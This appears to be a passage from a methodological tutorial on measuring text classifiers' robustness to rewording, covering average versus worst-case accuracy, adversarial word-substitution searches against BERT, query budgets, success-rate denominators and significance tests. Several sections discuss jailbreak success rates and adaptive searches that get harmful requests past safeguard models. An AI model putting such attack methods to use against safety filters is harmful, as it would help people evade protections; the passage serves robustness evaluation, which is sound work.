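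Yang and colleagues found that for 90.66% of reviews, the classifier withstood more than nine in ten random variants. But when they searched for variants that made it fail, under the same 25% limit, they found one for 89.9% of the reviews. Their search kept the most promising partly reworded versions at each step and looked ahead to choose the next word to replace. It needed to change only 4.52 words on average.

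The random variants probably changed many more words. Far more variants exist with 50 changed words than with five, so if every variant is equally likely to be drawn, nearly all those drawn will change close to the limit of 25% of the words, or about 53 in an average review. BERT was therefore much more vulnerable to four or five well-chosen replacements than to dozens of random ones.

The two percentages come from different samples. The search used 1,000 test reviews that BERT had originally labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues describe the source of the random variants as 1,000 randomly sampled test texts, which would include reviews that BERT had originally mislabelled. They may have left those out. A share of 90.66% is impossible with exactly 1,000 texts, because every share would be a multiple of 0.1%. On MR, a set of short film reviews, 90.97% of texts passed the same test, which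 is higher than BERT's accuracy of 89.60% on that set.

The conclusion holds under either reading. BERT's accuracy on all test reviews was about 9% under the search (0.9227 × 0.101), while the results for random variants imply an average-case accuracy of at least 75%. For at least 73% of all test reviews, BERT must have correctly labelled the original and more than nine in ten random variants, yet the search could still find a variant that BERT mislabelled.

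Yang and colleagues conclude that almost every text has misclassified variants close to it, but that these make up a small share of its variants. They think this explains why BERT works well on ordinary text and is still easy to fool. The explanation treats a writer's choice among synonyms as random. Writers prefer common words and combine them in regular ways, so the error rate on their wording could be higher or lower than the rate for random synonyms.

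### One word can be enough

The gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy can be large even if only one word changes. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tested BERT classifiers for news topics and short film reviews by trying every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 at every position in a text. The search took 197 GPU hours for the news data and 115 for the reviews.

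They then paired texts with words, and counted a pair as safe if the prediction stayed correct wherever the word was put in the text. On texts from the training data, 90.9% of the pairs were safe for news and 83.8% for reviews. But when they took test texts that BERT had labelled correctly and searched for a one-word change that would make it wrong, they found one for 82.7% of the news articles and 93.5% of the reviews.

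The share of safe pairs is an average over words, but it uses the worst position for each word, so it is stricter than average-case accuracy. Even so, an unsafe share of 9.1% means about 2,700 unsafe words for an average news article. The most effective 0.1% of words could each change the classifier's label for at least 38.7% of the news articles. For example, the classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology news after "online" was inserted. Because some words work on so many texts, the search tried only the 50 words that had changed labels most often.

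Xu and colleagues' count of safe pairs includes words that make no sense in the text. Their search also required a minimum sentence similarity, and human annotators judged that 87% of the news variants it produced and 93% of the review variants kept the original label.

The worst case changes greatly when fewer rewordings are allowed. Yang and colleagues tested BERT on short film reviews, replacing only one word at a time with one of at most five synonyms, and found a failing variant for 20% of the texts. Xu and colleagues found a failing variant for 93.5% of the texts in a version of the same data set. The samples and the trained classifiers differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the number of words the search could choose from.

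### Upper and lower limits on worst-case accuracy

A search can miss variants that the classifier gets wrong, so accuracy under search is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran three searches on the same 1,000 IMDB reviews with the same candidates. Accuracy was 28.6% under TextFooler, 12.9% under SemPSO, and 10.1% under their own method. Worst-case accuracy on these reviews is therefore at most 10.1%, whereas TextFooler alone would have put the limit at 28.6%.

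Accuracy under any fixed rewrite is also an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Romanou and colleagues report accuracy under the worst of several kinds of edit, which is an upper limit too. Suppose each of five kinds of edit makes a model fail a different 5% of the questions in a benchmark, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy falls by 5 points under each kind of edit, but worst-case accuracy across all five is 25 points below the original accuracy.

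A lower limit requires checking every variant or proving mathematically that none can fail. For the same rule and the same texts,

share of texts shown to be safe ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under search

Checking every variant is possible if only a few words may change. With m replaceable words and five synonyms for each, the number of variants with exactly r changed words is

C(m, r) × 5^r

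For m = 100, there are 500 variants with one changed word, about 124,000 with two and about 20 million with three. Yang and colleagues ran such a check on 200 sampled texts from each data set. In one of these, SNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. Only the second sentence, which is about eight words long, could be changed.

| Most words changed | IMDB (long reviews) | MR (short reviews) | SNLI (sentence pairs) |
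|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.34% | 80.00% | 28.57% |
| 2 | 74.09% | 60.00% | 11.99% |
| 3 | 61.52% | 43.50% | 7.63% |
| 4 | Not reported | 32.50% | 6.42% |

(The figures are the shares of texts on which BERT withstood every allowed variant. With 200 texts, the sampling error is about ±5 points at 87% and ±7 points at 62%.)

Proving a long review safe took an average of three seconds against one change, four minutes against two, and an hour and 47 minutes against three, so Yang and colleagues stopped at three.

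The 61.52% applies to three changed words, while the search that left 10.1% still classified correctly could change up to a quarter of the words, so the two figures don't conflict. Nor is 61.52% a lower limit on worst-case accuracy when a quarter of the words can change, because a classifier that stays correct whichever three words are changed may still fail when four are.

The short texts look more fragile in the table because each word is a larger share of the text. A limit set as a percentage of the words allows more changes in long texts, which can make them look more fragile instead. With up to 25% of words changed, the search succeeded on 89.9% of the long reviews and 65.0% of the short ones.

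A mathematical proof can cover far more variants than a program could test one by one. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) calculated upper and lower limits on how far a text can move in embedding space before its predicted label changes. They got the upper limit by searching for a replacement that changes the label. For the lower limit, they calculated the range of outputs that a whole region of the embedding space can produce. If the original label scores highest throughout that range, no replacement word in the region can change the prediction.

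In their illustration, "odd" is close enough to "strange" that the replacement is provably harmless. "Timeless" lies between the two limits, so its effect remains undecided. For some IMDB reviews, they proved that replacing any single word, even with one that made no sense, could not change the prediction. The models in that experiment were small CNNs that read at most 100 words of a review.

Such proofs tend to understate worst-case accuracy because the region around a word contains many points that correspond to no real word, and the calculated range of outputs is usually wider than the true one. A proof can therefore fail for a text that is safe against every real variant. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the share of texts proved safe and the share for which the best available search finds no variant that causes an error, and these two figures can be far apart.

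### Measures between the average and the worst case

Some researchers consider the average too lenient and the worst case too strict. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a measure that ignores a small share of failing variants. The tester chooses a tolerance ρ and counts the texts for which q_i is at most ρ:

accuracy at tolerance ρ = share of texts with q_i ≤ ρ

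At zero tolerance, this is worst-case accuracy. The 90.66% that Yang and colleagues reported is almost exactly this measure at a tolerance of 10%.

Average-case accuracy limits how many texts can fail. If the average error rate is e, at most a fraction e/ρ of the texts can have an error rate q_i above the tolerance ρ, since otherwise those texts alone would push the average above e. With an average error rate of 2% and a tolerance of 10%, at most 20% of the texts can fail, so at least 80% must pass.

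Robey and colleagues trained their models with conditional value at risk, a smoother measure from finance. For right-or-wrong predictions, it is the error rate among the worst share ρ of each text's variants, which is q_i/ρ, or 1 if q_i is larger than ρ. The table compares these measures on the two imaginary models.

| Measure | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | 98% | 98% |
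| Accuracy at 5% tolerance | 100% | 98% |
| Accuracy on the worst 5% of each text's variants | 60% | 98% |
| Accuracy at 1% tolerance | 0% | 98% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 98% |

The scattered model scores 100% at one tolerance and 0% at another, so a result at a single tolerance can mislead. Reporting quantiles of q_i avoids having to choose a tolerance. For example, a tester could report the median and 95th percentile error rates across texts.

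A fixed tolerance also affects short and long texts differently, because longer texts usually have more variants. With a tolerance of 1%, a text with 50 equally likely variants can have no failures, since a single failure makes q_i 2%. A text with a million equally likely variants can have 10,000 failures and still pass.

Small tolerances require many draws. If a 1% test draws 100 random variants per text and allows at most one failure, a text with a true q_i of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that q_i is below 1%, the tester needs 299 draws with no failures.

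Robey and colleagues tested their measure on images by slightly changing the value of every pixel. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for three ways of training a classifier. Adversarial training searches for harmful changes during training and teaches the model to withstand them.

| Training method | Original images | Random changes | At 1% tolerance | Under search |
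|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

Their method has the highest accuracy under random changes and at 1% tolerance, but its accuracy is close to zero under search. Good results at a small tolerance are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand someone who looks for failures. The standard model is about 7 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one under random changes but about 46 points less accurate under search, so which one looks more robust depends on the measure.

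In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed a continuous scale between the two extremes. The tester raises the loss on each variant to a power s, averages over the variants and takes the s-th root:

(average of loss^s)^(1/s)

Loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With s = 1, the formula gives the average loss over the variants. As s grows, the largest losses count for more, and the result approaches the loss on the worst variant.

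If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the scattered model scores 0.02 on each text at s = 1, 0.68 at s = 10 and 0.96 at s = 100. The concentrated model's average over all texts is 0.02 at all three values of s.

Random draws give poor estimates at high values of s, because the result then depends on rare variants that the draws usually miss. On CIFAR-10 with s = 1,000, Rice and colleagues got an estimate of 1.2 from 500 random draws. A method that starts with random changes and gradually moves towards those with a higher loss gave a more accurate estimate of 5.0, though this is still far below the loss of 18.1 that a direct search found.

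The scale gives a fuller picture than one average, but few users of a text classifier could say what a score at s = 10 means for their application. Accuracy after k random attempts, as in the table with 1 to 500 variants, also moves from the average towards the worst case as k increases, and k is easier to interpret than s.

### Measurements on recent language models

Many tests of language models report only average accuracy. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing the questions of BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, lowered the accuracy of Gemma3-12B from 82.45% to 81.99% with one method and to 81.37% with another. These drops of about half a point and one point are compatible with almost any worst-case accuracy, because each question can be paraphrased in many ways.

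*Same Question, Different Answers* measured average accuracy over several wordings and the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording. On the mathematics problems from the Llama example, GPT-4o (2024) scored 79.2% on the original wording and 78.3% on average, but it answered only 68.8% of the problems correctly in every wording. Its accuracy therefore fell by 0.9 points on average and 10.4 points in the worst case.

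The test used a sample of about 150 problems and a small set of paraphrases for each, not all possible ones. The 68.8% is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Nobody searched for difficult wordings, and the model's word choice was not random, so the extra failures came from ordinary paraphrases. (Human annotators agreed for 92 to 98% of the checked pairs that the paraphrase asked exactly the same thing, so a few failures may be the paraphrase's fault.)

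The problem occurred across the 13 models and four data sets in that paper. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but up to 47% of the question sets received conflicting answers. The questions were open-ended and covered facts and mathematics, so a classifier with two or three labels may well be more stable.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) compared several equivalent prompts for Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, and found that the answer to the best prompt could get twice the quality score of the answer to the worst. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the worst wording differs from model to model, and that measures such as the text's unusualness do little to identify it. A tester therefore can't measure the worst case for every model with one list of bad wordings.

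It can be hard to tell whether a search does damage because of the words it picks or the positions it changes. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares the search's replacements with random words or word fragments in the same positions, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of replacement. The paper tests GPT-2's predictions of text, not a classifier, but the same control would work for a classifier if the random replacements came from the list of allowed synonyms.

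### Ordinary writers and deliberate attackers

Average-case accuracy measures how often a classifier is correct when wording varies without anyone trying to cause an error. It is the natural measure for sorting customer complaints or survey answers. It also takes little computation, because one random variant per text gives an unbiased estimate and the usual paired tests apply.

The weakness of average-case accuracy is that it depends on the probability given to each variant. A thesaurus may offer one common synonym and nine rare ones. If the classifier fails only on the common one, a test that gives all ten equal probability reports an error rate of 10%, although real writers may use that word most of the time. Weighting words by how often people use them would help. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately cautious estimate for when the probabilities are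 unknown.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier still labels correctly when someone can choose any allowed wording. It matters for spam filters, misinformation detectors and classifiers that check a chatbot's output, because people have a reason to get past them. It doesn't depend on how likely a wording is, which suits these uses because an attacker will use a rare wording if it works.

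The main argument against worst-case accuracy is that it gives the same score to a text with one failing variant in a million and a text that fails on all of them. It is close to zero for many ordinary models when the rules allow many rewordings, so it may not distinguish between them. A single invalid variant can also make a text fail. Training for the worst case may reduce performance elsewhere, as it did for the adversarially trained image model, which lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

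Rice and colleagues argue that most people want something between average-case and worst-case robustness. That is reasonable for a system whose users reword a text a few times, but tolerating rare failures is unsafe if an attacker can search for them. If the attacker has a limited number of attempts, accuracy under a search with the same limit is more relevant.

Neither measure alone determines which model is better. If both models filter spam, a spammer who rewrites messages at random needs about 50 attempts on average to get any given message past the scattered model. The concentrated model stops 98% of the messages no matter how often the spammer rewrites them.

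For honest users, the scattered model can be the better choice. If it sends a customer's complaint to the wrong department, rewording the complaint will fix the problem 98% of the time. With the concentrated model, 2% of customers will reach the wrong department however they reword their complaints.

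## What a drop found by search can be compared with

A search selects each variant because it causes an error, so McNemar's test can't show whether the resulting drop is larger than chance would produce. The tester has to compare the drop with something other than zero.

### Why zero is the wrong comparison

Most searches start only from texts that the classifier labels correctly. The other texts stay wrong, so there are no helpful flips and the accuracy drop is b/n, which can't be negative. The same is true if the search covers every text but counts the original as an allowed variant, since a text that starts out wrong already has a failing variant.

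Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. It has a 2% chance of mislabelling each variant of those 900 and an 18% chance of correctly labelling each variant of the other 100. Testing one random variant per text gives about 18 new errors and 18 corrections, so rewording has no average effect on accuracy. But a search that tries ten independent variants of each correctly labelled text finds an error for about 165 of them (900 × (1 − 0.98^10)). Accuracy falls by 16.5 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of practically zero.

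That p-value is uninformative. If helpful flips can't occur, a single harmful flip found by the search disproves the null hypothesis of no drop, and six are enough for an exact p-value of 0.03, however large the test set is.

Some searches look for rewordings that change any prediction, including wrong ones. With two labels, changing a wrong prediction corrects it, but accuracy still tends to drop because the classifier usually has more correct predictions than wrong ones. If the search changes the same share s of correct and wrong predictions, a classifier with 90% accuracy loses 0.9s and gains 0.1s, so its accuracy drops by 0.8s.

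Singh and colleagues' program tried candidate replacement words until one flipped the CNN's prediction. The 86.2% for the adjective–noun rule is therefore accuracy under search, which is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, even though the replacement results look like average drops.

The average effect of that rule could be much smaller. Suppose every review offered 21 candidates, as the phrase "good thing" did, and only one of them caused an error in each review that flipped. A randomly chosen candidate would then lower accuracy by about 0.2 points instead of 3.9, before counting any flips that correct errors. If all 21 caused an error, the random drop would also be 3.9 points. The published accuracies are compatible with both cases. Rules that offer more candidates also have more chances to cause an error, which may explain some of the differences between the eight rules.

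### Random variants with the same budget

It is useful to compare a drop found by search with one found by trying random variants. For each text, the tester counts how many times the search ran the classifier, draws that many random variants under the same perturbation rule, and checks whether the classifier gets any of them wrong. Either method can find an error that the other misses, so McNemar's test applies again. The null hypothesis is now that the search is no better than random attempts at finding errors.

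If random variants find as many errors as the search, the errors are common enough for a persistent user to find by accident. The scattered model fails on 2% of every text's variants, so 100 random attempts per text find an error in 87% of texts. A search that needs 100 runs per text to reach 87% is therefore no better than random sampling.

The budget has to include every run of the classifier. Before replacing any words, TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, which takes about 215 runs for an average IMDB review. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced this search in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and used it to lower BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 runs per review. A tester who tried that many random variants of each text would find an error in 97% of texts even if only 0.3% of each text's variants failed.

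*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) uses a matched baseline for image classifiers, with about as many random samples as the search makes queries. For text classifiers, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues added ten random word fragments to the end of a text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They drew new fragments until the classifier made a mistake or they reached a set limit.

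Without a baseline that makes the same number of attempts, it is easy to mistake the effect of trying more often for the effect of the search strategy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of text. On a sample of 465 combinations of a question and an attack method, a single proposed edit flipped 13.1% of the answers, while an adaptive search flipped 43.2%. The search could make 64 to 1,024 queries per question, depending on the attack method. If every proposal had an independent 13.1% chance of success, four proposals would have a 43% chance of at least one success.

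Proposals for the same question probably tend to fail together, so random repetition would need more than four proposals. A fair test would compare the search with a version that gets the same number of proposals but ignores Jev's responses. The difference between their results would show how much adapting to those responses contributes.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. One published comparison gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the older one had only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

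Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although that study used a different automatic judge to score the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend repeated sampling as the baseline a new method has to beat.

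### Two models under the same search

A tester can also compare the drops found by search for two models to see which model is more robust. The same search is run against each model separately, with the same texts, perturbation rule and budget. Either model may withstand the search on a text where the other fails, so McNemar's test is valid for the difference between them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared text classifiers this way. They allowed at most 50 synonyms per word and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. A search could change up to 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, and they capped the number of classifier runs at 50 times the number of words in the text. On AG News, an ordinary BERT classified 94.5% of the original texts correctly, and a version trained on misclassified variants classified 94.4%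 correctly. TextFooler reduced these accuracies to 19.1% and 38.6%.

The ranking of training methods can depend on the search. In that comparison, two other methods, MixADA and PGD-K, changed order: MixADA was more accurate under TextFooler (37.5% versus 24.8%) but slightly less accurate under BERT-Attack (39.1% versus 39.4%). Running several searches and counting a text as a failure if any of them succeeds gives a tighter upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

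Testing a model on variants found by searching against another model is different from running a new search against it. Hu and colleagues found their variants by searching against Jev. These variants flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct answers and between 34.0% and 51.7% of the correct answers from each of eight open models. A new search against each open model would probably find more errors, so a figure below 46.3% doesn't show that a model is more robust than Jev.

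Small samples are another problem. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, a comparison of Jev with general-purpose language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive search on requests that the models were supposed to block. The search got 5 out of 50 past Jev and 11 out of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, but they note that this difference could be due to chance.

If both searches used the same 50 requests, the p-value depends on how many requests got past both Jev and GPT-6 Astra. It is 0.03 if all five requests that got past Jev also got past GPT-6 Astra, 0.07 if four of them did, and 0.21 if none did. Publishing the result for each request would show which p-value is correct.

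### Accuracy at each budget

Accuracy under search usually falls as the query budget grows, so a single accuracy figure depends on when the tester stopped. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) points out that there is no established protocol for choosing a budget and sets no limit on queries. The 2021 comparison of text classifiers allows 2,200 queries for an average news article of 44 words and 10,400 for an average film review of 208 words.

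A curve of accuracy against budget avoids this problem. The tester runs one long search on each text and records when it first finds an error. This gives the accuracy at every smaller budget, provided that the search's early steps don't depend on the total budget. If the curve is still falling at the end, a longer search would probably find more errors. If it is flat, this search has little left to find, though a different one might find more.

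Howe and colleagues found that an attack's success rate rose smoothly with the computation it used, both before and after they trained models to resist it. For one spam classifier, attacks using a given amount of computation succeeded on about half of the texts before this training and on fewer than 10% after a small amount of it. An attacker who used more computation could still raise that share. A success rate such as 10% is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation used.

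When comparing two models, the tester should fix the search budget in advance. Choosing the budget at which the curves are furthest apart exaggerates the difference, just as picking the most significant of several rules does.

### Rules chosen on the test set

Searching separately for each text leads to a claim about the worst case for that text. If the search instead picks a general rule, such as replacing "good" with "fantastic" before every noun, the claim is about texts in general, so the tester has to score the rule on texts that weren't used to choose it.

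Suppose a tester tries 200 rules that have no true effect on the same 1,000 texts. At a 5% flip rate, the measured drops vary around zero with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the results are independent, the largest drop will be about 1.9 points. The rule that produced it would cause an average drop of zero on new texts.

Singh and colleagues applied their general rules to "the same dataset" they had used to find them. In the extreme case, a rule applies to only one review, so using it again repeats the flip that led to its selection. Hundreds of such rules could cause a noticeable drop on those reviews and almost none on others.

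The LSTM and DistilBERT results are less prone to this bias, because neither model was used to select the rules. But the same reviews may be hard for different classifiers, so some of the bias could carry over. DistilBERT's 1-point drop exceeds sampling noise for these rules, but new reviews might give a smaller drop.

Splitting the data would fix this:

1. Divide the 36,752 test reviews at random into two halves, keeping reviews of the same product together.
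2. Search for replacements on the first half. Fix the list of rules, their order and the number of words to change.
3. Apply the rules once to the second half with all three models, and count the harmful and helpful flips there.

In the second half, the rules can correct mistakes as well as cause them, so McNemar's test is valid even for the CNN. With about 18,400 reviews and a 5% flip rate, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.5 points. The tester could also find the rules on the training reviews and keep the whole test set for scoring. The search may find fewer rules because the classifier was trained on those reviews, but this doesn't bias the final result.

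People can also introduce selection when they design attacks. In the comparison of Jev with language models, Li and colleagues added five of their 13 attack families after seeing the first results, to build on what had worked. If they tested the additions on the same cases, the success rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new cases.

### Success rates and their denominators

Many papers report a search's success rate instead of the classifier's accuracy, and usually count only texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly. Howe and colleagues explain that without this restriction, a mistake could reflect poor ability at the task rather than a lack of robustness. If A is the original accuracy and s is the success rate among correctly labelled texts,

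accuracy under search = A × (1 − s)

The IMDB results of Yang and colleagues for BERT, whose original accuracy was 92.27%, give four different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among correctly labelled reviews | 899/1,000 | 89.9% |
| Accuracy under search on those reviews | 101/1,000 | 10.1% |
| Accuracy under search on all reviews | 92.27% × 0.101 | 9.3% |
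| Accuracy drop on all reviews | 92.27% × 0.899 | 83.0 points |

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* defines accuracy under attack as 100% minus the success rate, which would give 10.1% here if the success rate counts only correctly labelled reviews. The difference is small for an accurate classifier but not for a weak one. On one difficult task used by Howe and colleagues, a small model's original accuracy was about 61%. With a 50% success rate, its accuracy under search would be about 30%, but subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 50%.

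Which of two classifiers ranks as more robust can depend on whether they are compared by the search's success rate or by accuracy under search. If a search succeeds on 50% of the texts that a 95% accurate classifier gets right, accuracy under search is 47.5%. If it succeeds on 45% of the texts that an 80% accurate classifier gets right, that classifier looks more robust by success rate, but its accuracy under search is only 44%.

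Published definitions of success rate aren't always clear. In their 2021 comparison, Li and colleagues divide by "all texts attempted", which could mean every text or only those that the search attacked. Their figures for BERT under TextFooler show that it means only those attacked. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 19.1% under search, which implies a success rate of 79.8% among correctly labelled texts, close to the 79.6% they report. Dividing by all texts would give 75.4%.

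Removing invalid variants also changes the denominator. Hu and colleagues used a language model to review their variants and discarded 28% of them because the correct answer might have changed. The 46.3% success rate against Jev applies to the variants that remained. Counting every discarded variant as a failed search would lower the rate to roughly 33%, assuming that the review discarded a similar share of the attacks on Jev's correct answers. The true rate for valid variants could be higher than 33%, because a longer search might have found valid replacements for some of the discarded ones.

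A success rate also has sampling error. For 899 successes in 1,000 texts, the 95% interval is

0.899 ± 1.96 × √(0.899 × 0.101/1,000) = 88.0% to 91.8%

Multiplying the remaining share by 92.27% gives an accuracy under search of 7.6% to 11.0%. For small samples or rates near 0% or 100%, a Wilson interval is more reliable. It runs from about 4% to 21% for 5 successes in 50, and from about 13% to 35% for 11 in 50. These intervals describe how the same search would do on other texts, but don't account for errors that the search missed.

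### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A successful search proves that a failing variant exists, as long as the variant is valid and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text. A failed search doesn't prove that the text has none, because the search may have run out of budget, followed an unhelpful strategy or contained a bug.

A search can miss variants that the classifier gets wrong. On IMDB, TextFooler found no such variant for 286 reviews, but at least 185 of them (65%) had one, because the stronger search by Yang and colleagues failed on only 101 reviews in total.

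One way to check a search is to test it on a classifier with known errors. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes such a test for image classifiers. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every input has a misclassified neighbour, then checks whether the search finds that neighbour. The tester also samples neighbours at random to check whether the planted errors are too easy to find.

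*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applied this test to the code behind an earlier claim that an image classifier was robust. The search passed only 60% of the tests, so its failure to find errors in the real classifier was weak evidence that there were none.

For texts, the tester can use cases small enough to check exhaustively. If only one word may change, a program can try every variant and find all the texts that have a failing one. The tester can then run the search under the same limit and count how many of those texts it misses. Missing many shows that the search is too weak, though a search that misses few may still fail when more words can change.

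### Searching a model with random output

A search is even harder to interpret if the model's answers are partly random. Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of mislabelling a text each time, however the text is worded. The probability of at least one error in 100 queries is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

A search that stops at the first error would therefore report a failing variant for 63% of the texts, even though rewording had no effect. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that such a model has no fixed set of failing inputs, because it can label the same input correctly on one run and wrongly on another.

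Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied this effect with image classifiers. If a model labels an input correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p^N. Its apparent robustness therefore falls with every attempt, even if the input stays the same. Using the same random numbers each time removes the effect, but testers should then repeat the test with other random numbers, since an error may occur with only one set.

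The errors are a real weakness if an attacker can resubmit a message until it gets through, but rewording doesn't cause them. The tester can separate the effect of rewording from the effect of repeated attempts by sending the unchanged text as many times as the search queries the model.

A tester can confirm a failure simply by ignoring the answer that stopped the search and running the chosen variant again. In the example, the new run would also be wrong only 1% of the time, which cuts false failures from 63% to 0.6% of texts. If the search resumes whenever the rerun doesn't confirm the failure, the figure rises to about 1%.

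Several runs are better than one, because a real failure may not happen every time. The tester could send both the original and the variant 20 times and count a failure only if the model mislabels the variant in most runs and the original in few. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends repeating the steps of the search as well, to find errors that persist when the random numbers change.

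The number of queries also matters when measuring background noise. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.17% of Jev's correct answers changed when they resent identical requests. That rate is the right comparison for a chosen variant that gets one new run, but it is too low for errors found during the search. If every question had a 0.17% chance of an error per query, 96 queries would produce at least one error on 15% of the questions. The actual share is probably lower, since random changes likely come from a few borderline questions. Hu and colleagues' search also continued until an answer was wrong by a clear margin, which reduces the risk of stopping at a small random change.

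## How the choice of model changes the result

In the second Wells Fargo experiment, which model lost the most accuracy depended on how many words changed. With one changed word per review, DistilBERT lost 1.0 point, the CNN 2.7 and the LSTM 3.0. With three changed words, DistilBERT lost 4.6 points, the CNN 4.4 and the LSTM 4.2.

Singh and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's small one-word drop to its transformer architecture. They argue that replacing one word has little effect because a transformer represents each word using the words around it. Their experiment can't confirm this. The replacement rules came from a search on the CNN, so they contain words that caused errors in the CNN and may leave out words that would do the same in DistilBERT. A search on DistilBERT might well find a larger one-word drop. DistilBERT was also trained on a large body of general text before the reviews, which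 could explain its small drop just as well.

DistilBERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers at every number of changed words, so someone choosing among them for these reworded reviews would still pick it, despite its larger drop in accuracy with three changes.

### Testing whether two models differ

To compare two models' drops, the tester compares them text by text. Each model gets the usual flip score of +1, −1 or 0 on each text. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives a difference D for each text. The mean of D is the difference between the two drops, and its 95% interval is

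mean of D ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of D) / √n

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) uses this design for programs written by language models. It tests four models on 900 tasks. For each of the six pairs of models, it calculates the difference between the two models' robustness scores on each task and runs a paired t-test, with Holm's correction.

Two models can have equal drops in accuracy even if only one drop is statistically significant, so the common shortcut of testing each drop separately and calling the model with the significant drop less robust is wrong. In both cases used earlier to explain McNemar's test, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on 1,000 texts, but the drop was significant only in the case with nine harmful flips and no helpful ones.

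The table of results by Kostić and colleagues contains many pairs of results where this mistake is easy to make. With syntax rewrites on MMLU, gemma-3-4b lost 1.3 points (p below 0.01) and gemma-3-1b lost 0.8 points, which was not significant. The p-values imply a standard error of at least 0.4 points for each drop. If the two models' flips are unrelated, the interval for the difference is 0.5 ± 1.1 points or wider. It would exclude zero only if their scores were correlated at about 0.8 or more, which seems unlikely for models of such different ability.

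Detecting a difference between two models' drops usually takes more texts than detecting one model's drop. If each model has a 5% flip rate and their flips are unrelated, the difference between their drops has twice the variance of either drop alone. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes about 7,800 texts, compared with about 3,900 for a 1-point drop in one model. If the models tend to flip on the same texts in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, detecting the difference also takes about 3,900 texts.

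The Wells Fargo results lack flip counts but allow a rough comparison of DistilBERT and the LSTM, neither of which the search used. At one changed word, DistilBERT has an advantage of 2.0 points under these rules. This exceeds sampling noise, because the margin is ±0.9 points even with the most flips that the accuracies allow and the least favourable correlation between the models. At three changed words, the LSTM has an advantage of 0.4 points, but the margin could be anywhere from about ±0.3 points (with 5% flip rates and unrelated flips) to ±1.0, so the reversal may be noise.

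Models also differ in how noisy their accuracy drops are. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* reports how much the variance of an accuracy change shrinks when the tester pairs each distorted image with its original. On one of its image sources, the paired variance was 42% of the unpaired variance for one group of models and 63% for another. Pairing therefore reduced the standard error by 35% for the first group and 21% for the second, so the same drop could be statistically significant for one group but not the other.

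### Allowing for the original accuracy

A model with higher original accuracy can lose more accuracy, so some researchers divide the drop by the original accuracy. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) does this when comparing two diffusion language models with ordinary language models of similar size. Diffusion models start from a fully masked answer and fill in the words over several steps, while ordinary models write from left to right. The inputs contained 32 kinds and degrees of noise, including typos, deleted words and synonyms.

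On trivia questions, the accuracy of a diffusion model called LLaDA fell 5.7 points, from 18.5% to an average of 12.8%, while LLaMA-3's fell 22.2 points, from 54.5% to 32.3%. The losses are much closer as a share of original accuracy, at 31% for LLaDA and 41% for LLaMA-3.

Yadav and colleagues argue that this division stops differences in original accuracy from skewing the comparison, although they advise reading the relative drop together with the accuracy under noise. The division assumes that noise is equally likely to turn any correct answer into a wrong one. But the few questions that LLaDA got right were probably among the easiest, and noise may cause fewer errors on easy questions than on the harder ones that only LLaMA-3 could answer.

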